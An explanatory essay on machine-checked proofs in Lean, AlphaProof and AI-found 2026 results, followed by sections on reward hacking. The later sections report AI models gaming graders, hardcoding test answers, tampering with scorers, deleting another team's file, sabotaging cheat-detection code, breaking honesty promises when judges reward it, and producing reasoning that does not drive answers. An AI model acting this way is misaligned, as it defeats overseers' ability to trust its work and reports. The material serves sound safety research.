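Training a model with an answer key works only on problems that somebody has already solved. A proof checker can check whether a proof is valid even if nobody has proved the theorem before. In October and November 2026, language models settled several famous open questions with proofs checked in Lean. According to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Lean is the most popular language among mathematicians for writing proofs that a computer can check.

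### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats mathematics as code. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces it with a theorem that says 2 equals 2. A complete version is

theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl

The statement comes after the first colon and the proof after "by". This proof is a single tactic, an instruction that carries out one step. The tactic is "rfl", which proves an equality whose two sides are the same. Abramov starts with "sorry" instead, a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. A model rewarded only for closing goals would soon learn to write "sorry" every time, so a training program has to count it as a failure.

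Longer proofs use many tactics, and after each one Lean shows what remains to be proved. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory do this check by hand, but there are usually too many steps to do it without a computer.

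The kernel applies the same rules whether or not anyone can follow the proof, so its result doesn't depend on human skill, but a preference model learns the mistakes of the people it was trained on. Lean also checks the reasoning, whereas an answer key can reward a lucky guess. In the running example, if B is a mathematical statement with a valid Lean proof, the kernel accepts that proof even though more people answer A.

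Lean can itself contain errors, and its developers have fixed a bug that could have made it accept a false proof. A second checker written by other people reduces this risk, since both would have to accept the same false proof.

### Stating the theorem

People still have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

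Nobody could prove this version, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be at least 3 and also less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can also redefine the natural numbers so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

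For some theorems, checking the statement takes a lot of work. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains definitions that experts have checked, but it doesn't yet cover everything. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

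### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind built a system called AlphaProof to learn from Lean's verdicts. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a language model combined with a tree search like the one used for Go, with tactics in place of moves. They trained it in four steps:

1. They pre-trained the model on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
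2. They fine-tuned it on human proofs from Mathlib. Each of about 300,000 examples paired the goals at one point in a proof with the tactic that the human author used next.
3. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. When Lean accepted a proof or refutation, the model trained on it. Each tactic cost one point, so shorter proofs scored higher.

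The first two steps are imitative and the last is non-imitative. The translations didn't all have to be faithful, because a faulty one still gave AlphaProof a problem to learn from, though a different one. If Gemini dropped a condition and made a theorem false, for example, AlphaProof could learn from refuting it. Gemini could also produce many versions of each original problem.

When a problem was still too hard after this training, AlphaProof kept learning during the test. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases and simpler versions, and AlphaProof trained on them before returning to the original. A model that never proves a theorem has no successful proof to learn from, but it may prove some of the easier variants and learn steps that the original needs. In Go, self-play against an equally strong opponent serves a similar purpose.

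At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five students had solved. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth, bringing their combined score to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, whereas students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics.

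AlphaProof beat most of the students, but the organisers already had a solution to every problem, so it solved nothing that people had not solved before. However, its training is better documented than that of the 2026 systems, and it shows how a model can start with human proofs and then learn from millions of problems supplied without proofs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

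Alpöge contributed much of the strategy. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two different ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding the search towards a similar situation for the full problem. Claude then did much of the technical work and supplied some of the decisive ideas, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line." The argument repeats a number-theoretic construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested repeating it about √X times for a sum of length X.

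Earlier AI work also helped. Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6. A number theorist writing in Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) didn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI systems and how much from better models and more computing power, but thought it was "surely some of both". The announcement of Alpöge's result doesn't describe Claude's training.

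The theorem was already stated in Mathlib, so people didn't have to rely on Alpöge's or Claude's version of it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved, based on set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

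*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, and its five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checks.

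People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide to the argument for the original hypothesis. The second draft, from November 22, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it doesn't prove outright. These gaps don't affect the result of Lean's check, because the guide is only an aid to studying the proof.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

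The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than 0. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

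On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes it. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the running time is

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so no fixed c can work. It shrinks extremely slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant hidden by the O, it is about 1.05 for 1,000 variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. The algorithm is therefore important for what it says about the limits of computation, but this formula promises no speed-up on problems of practical size.

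OpenAI credited an internal AI system with the result, according to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026). Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, led the outside effort to understand and present the result, and recruited the two researchers who had proposed the hypothesis. Xu (2026) reports in the newspaper *China Science Daily* that one of them, Russell Impagliazzo, found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release.

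Anthropic published its own refutation the same week. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) says that an internal Claude research model wrote 14 million tokens and found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement on the paper's origin doesn't mention the model's training.

The two releases also show why it matters which statement Lean has checked. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic used other instances of the same models to review its Lean proof and compare it with the printed one. Copies of a model may overlook the same mismatch between the two proofs, though Lean would still have rejected an invalid step in the formal one.

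Two researchers posted simpler proofs of the AI's result within days, and a month later Cook (2026) described another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People could therefore learn from the result and improve on the AI's explanation, even though they hadn't found it first.

### Which kind of training made the difference

The systems behind the 2026 results learned both from human text in pre-training and from reinforcement learning. The results alone don't show which kind of training was responsible, or whether reinforcement learning created new abilities or only made existing ones more reliable.

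Lean could also have helped without changing the models. Suppose a purely imitative model has one chance in 10,000 of writing a valid proof on each attempt. In 10,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one, and Lean can identify it. Such a model could find proofs that no person has recorded, without ever being trained on a reward.

A fair test would have two copies of the same base model, only one of them trained on Lean's verdicts, search for proofs of the same open problems with the same computing power. The companies' announcements don't include such a comparison. They do show that a model first trained on human text can find proofs that people had not found, much as AlphaGo Master started with human games and went on to beat top professionals.

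### Work without an exact check

Lean can't judge some of mathematicians' work, including how well they explain a proof. The first version of OpenAI's refutation was correct but unreadable, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's muddled but often successful reasoning. A model may be able to write clearly but not do so unless someone asks or rewards it. When the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of another AI-generated proof, Claude produced one, according to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026).

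Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI. Results from tests on AI research have so far been less impressive than the proofs. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several 2026 models a measurable research goal and no internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

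A problem can have a measurable goal and still be less favorable than theorem proving. Lean can check a short proof quickly and gives the same result every time, whereas a training experiment costs more and its result varies by chance. Suppose chance alone typically moves a test score by one percentage point, and a model tries 100 useless changes. The best of them will appear to help by about 2.5 points. Repeating the experiment can expose the mistake, but it takes money that could have been spent testing a new idea.

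Prime Intellect tested models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, not the internal ones that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so part of the gap between its results and the proofs could come from weaker models.

In another test, models tried to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy in less time. According to the title of the report, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 led both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in it.

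Judging a whole research project is harder still. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions that human researchers had already studied but not yet published results on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. A second model, working with different software, failed in much the same way. The sample is small, and researchers may favor their own approach to a question, but the agents struggled mostly with parts of research that no program can check. *Evaluations and Measurement* describes this experiment as a way to test claims that AI can improve itself.

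## Judges that can be gamed

Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Most automatic judges are less thorough. Training can therefore make a model better at passing the check without making it much better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose developers train a model to write a program that counts the days between any two dates, and score every program on the same ten pairs. A program that just lists the ten expected answers passes every test but fails on almost any other pair. Before training, the model writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts and one that lists the answers once in 100. Both kinds of program score 1, so under the formula for training with a KL penalty, both become more likely by the same factor, and the lists stay ten times as common as the correct programs. If training continues until nearly every program passes, the pass rate rises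 from 1.1% to almost 100%, but only about 9% of the programs are correct.

Testing each program on new, randomly chosen dates would keep the lists from earning points, but it wouldn't stop a program that interferes with the scoring itself.

A purely imitative model would write such lists about as rarely as the programmers it learned from. Imitation reproduces people's mistakes, such as the superstitions in web text, at roughly the rate people make them. Training on a score amplifies any output that exploits the judge's mistakes, even if it was rare at first. In the running example, suppose one person in a thousand gives a nonsensical fourth answer, D, and a faulty answer key awards it 2 points while B gets 1. An imitator answers D once in a thousand times, but with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best-scoring model answers D about 99% of the time.

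How quickly a cheat spreads depends on how common it already is and how much it gains. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the push towards a behaviour in each batch of training at

κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant for the training method, π is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, and Ā is its average advantage. A cheat in 1% of outputs with an advantage of 2 gets the same push as an honest method in 10% of outputs with an advantage of 0.2. After fitting the constant on a single run, the researchers predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Measurements from before training also told them whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

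Training can't reinforce a cheat that the model never tries. In a puzzle world with small models, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found that each run learned a rare action either everywhere or not at all. A run had an even chance of learning the action when about 35 groups of attempts were expected to include a success with it. If cheats behave the same way, one that appears in one attempt in 1,000 and always succeeds would need about 2,200 groups of 16 to reach even odds. Of two runs with the same settings, one could then learn the cheat everywhere and the other not at all.

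### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks can make a model misbehave more widely. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat, then rewarded it on coding tasks from Anthropic's training where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

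Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts improved the model's behaviour in chat but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. More varied safety training and preventing the cheating both worked better. The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

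*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the pattern. Misalignment rose when a model began to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers then tried to get the same protection by fine-tuning a model on documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model stated this belief even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not prevent the misalignment.

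The prompts may help because they reduce the conflict between what developers ask for and what they reward. When a prompt permits cheating, a model that cheats is still following instructions, so rewarding it doesn't teach it to ignore them. The Anthropic experiment is good evidence that cheating can spread into other behaviour, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary training, because the researchers first taught the model how to cheat.

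### Whether models aim at the score

A model that tries to satisfy its judge acts just like one that tries to do the task, as long as the judge rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tells the two apart by changing what a model believes about its judge. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

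The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the judge prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse this. If R is the share of programs that mainly use double quotation marks, the measure is

logit R(judge prefers double, users single) − logit R(judge prefers single, users double)

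where logit R is log(R / (1 − R)). A positive result means that the model sides with the judge. An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference, and it failed because models assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the judge, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time.

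They then applied it to different stages of one reward-training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the judge, while conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task:

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the judge rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the judge rewards honesty |
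|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late model already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the change came mostly from the documents that said the judge rewards honesty, which made the model much more honest. Such a model is better than one that lies whatever it believes, but its honesty may depend on what it believes earns a reward.

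Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the judge from 33 to 86 percentage points. This suggests that cheating and reward-seeking strengthen together, at least in coding.

The trend in o3 was stronger on some tests than others, and it may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and did not find the effect. The models differ in many ways, probably including the amount of reward training, so this doesn't overturn the finding for o3. But it is evidence that rewarding answers doesn't automatically make a model seek reward.

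#### Why varied training could favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings. Working out what the judge rewards is one such strategy.

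Suppose each useful update multiplies the odds of a habit by 1.01, and training consists of 1,000 updates. With only one kind of task, a habit specific to that task and a general habit of pleasing the judge both get 1,000 updates, so whichever was more common at first stays ahead. With ten kinds of task, each specific habit gets 100 updates, and its odds grow by a factor of 2.7. The general habit still gets 1,000, and its odds grow by a factor of about 21,000. It can overtake the specific habits even if it started 1,000 times rarer.

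A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same conclusion. With enough variety in the settings, reward-seeking comes to dominate however rare it is at first. On a log-log plot, the variety needed rises roughly in a straight line with that initial rarity. The argument assumes that what the model learns about judges in one setting carries over to the others, and that reward-seeking earns as much in each setting as a habit specific to that setting.

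Variety also favors a general habit of doing what the user asks, provided the judge rewards it. Only tasks on which the two habits score differently can favor one over the other, and a flawed judge creates such tasks.

A model could also seek reward as a means to some hidden long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such a model has to take the extra step of reasoning about when seeking reward no longer serves that goal. If the model never uses this step during training, the step may fade, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

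### Cheating rates in current models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using.

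| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a model can go through modern training and still rarely cheat. We can't tell from these figures which part of training made the difference, because the models also differ in size, pre-training text and safety training. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model before and after each stage.

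Cheating rates also depend on the prompt. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Strict instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. A low rate can therefore reflect strict instructions as well as good training.

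### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

An answer check does not assess how the model reached its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, published in April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested how training with such a check affects a model's written reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two things before and after training.

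The researchers tested whether the reasoning mattered by cutting it off at different points and making the model answer at once. If the model gives its final answer the same probability after a few words as after the whole text, the reasoning contributed nothing. They tested whether the reasoning was checkable by removing the stated answer and asking another model to work it out from the reasoning, with and without the original question. The reasoning passed if both attempts gave the same answer.

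Accuracy improved, but reasoning mattered less on 19 of the 40 tasks and became less checkable on 17. On some tasks the model wrote a vague plan and then gave an answer it had effectively already chosen. Where the reasoning scored low on both measures, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. Much of the problem may therefore come from tasks that this model can solve without reasoning in words. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the reasoning reliably improved.

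Yu and colleagues found that a little imitation helped. On eight tasks with poor scores, they fine-tuned the model on explanations by o3-mini, without the final answers, before reward training. With 64 examples, about 65% of the reasoning was checkable after reward training, compared with less than 10% without examples. Accuracy also rose from about 30% to at least 50%. DeepSeek similarly used rewritten solutions to make R1 readable.

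An added reward can also be a remedy, as imitation can. Rewarding reasoning for being checkable or for mattering to the answer improved both qualities without lowering accuracy. The researchers worried that a model might earn this reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when they removed restatements of the question.

### Do models behave well because they imitate people?

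Byrnes argues that today's models are fairly mild because they get most of their abilities from copying people. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes predicted that more powerful systems will instead rely on reinforcement learning and planning. Byrnes expects these systems to be ruthless, meaning indifferent to people except where people affect the system's goals, unless researchers solve a difficult technical problem. Byrnes put the chance of catastrophe at about 90%.

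A system that continues learning without people and invents whole new fields of science needs some standard for deciding which ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this standard will act as an objective to maximise, and that after enough updates the system will retain little of what it learned from human text. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* raises a similar concern about current methods, since a model's character can drift during reward training that uses at least as much computation as pre-training.

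Some critics dispute the premise that models' abilities still come mostly from imitation. If they are right, the mild behavior of current models is evidence that models can get a lot of reward training and still behave well. Liron, who largely shares Byrnes' fears, was surprised that coding agents had become so capable and stayed friendly and obedient.

Other critics accept the premise but deny that ruthlessness follows, because people also learn from rewards and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees about people, and studies how the brain's reward system produces kindness. The critics add that a model with human-like values could notice when a goal conflicts with those values and correct its course, and that developers could repeat character training as the model learns.

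Byrnes replies that character training works because, in human text, a promise to be honest usually precedes honest behaviour. The further a model moves from that text, the less reason we have to expect the connection to hold. Developers could instead use a fixed judge of good character, but strong training would tend to exploit that judge's mistakes. This reply is persuasive for a system that learns for centuries without supervision, but weaker for current models, whose developers can test them and correct the judge between rounds of training.

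Developers can also reward good conduct directly. OpenAI reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of alignment tests, including in areas not used for training and under adversarial pressure. This counts against the idea that reward training always makes models worse. However, a reward-seeking model could also do well on such tests if it recognised what the judge would reward. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but shares part of Byrnes' worry and remains very worried about future models.

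Imitation does not guarantee good conduct either, since people also write cruel and dishonest text. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, training models to copy correct mathematics solutions made them comply with dangerous requests more often. OpenAI notes that training on a narrow fault such as insecure code can lead to wider misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models given common remedies for this wider misalignment can still misbehave when the context contains certain triggers, so they may pass tests that lack those triggers.
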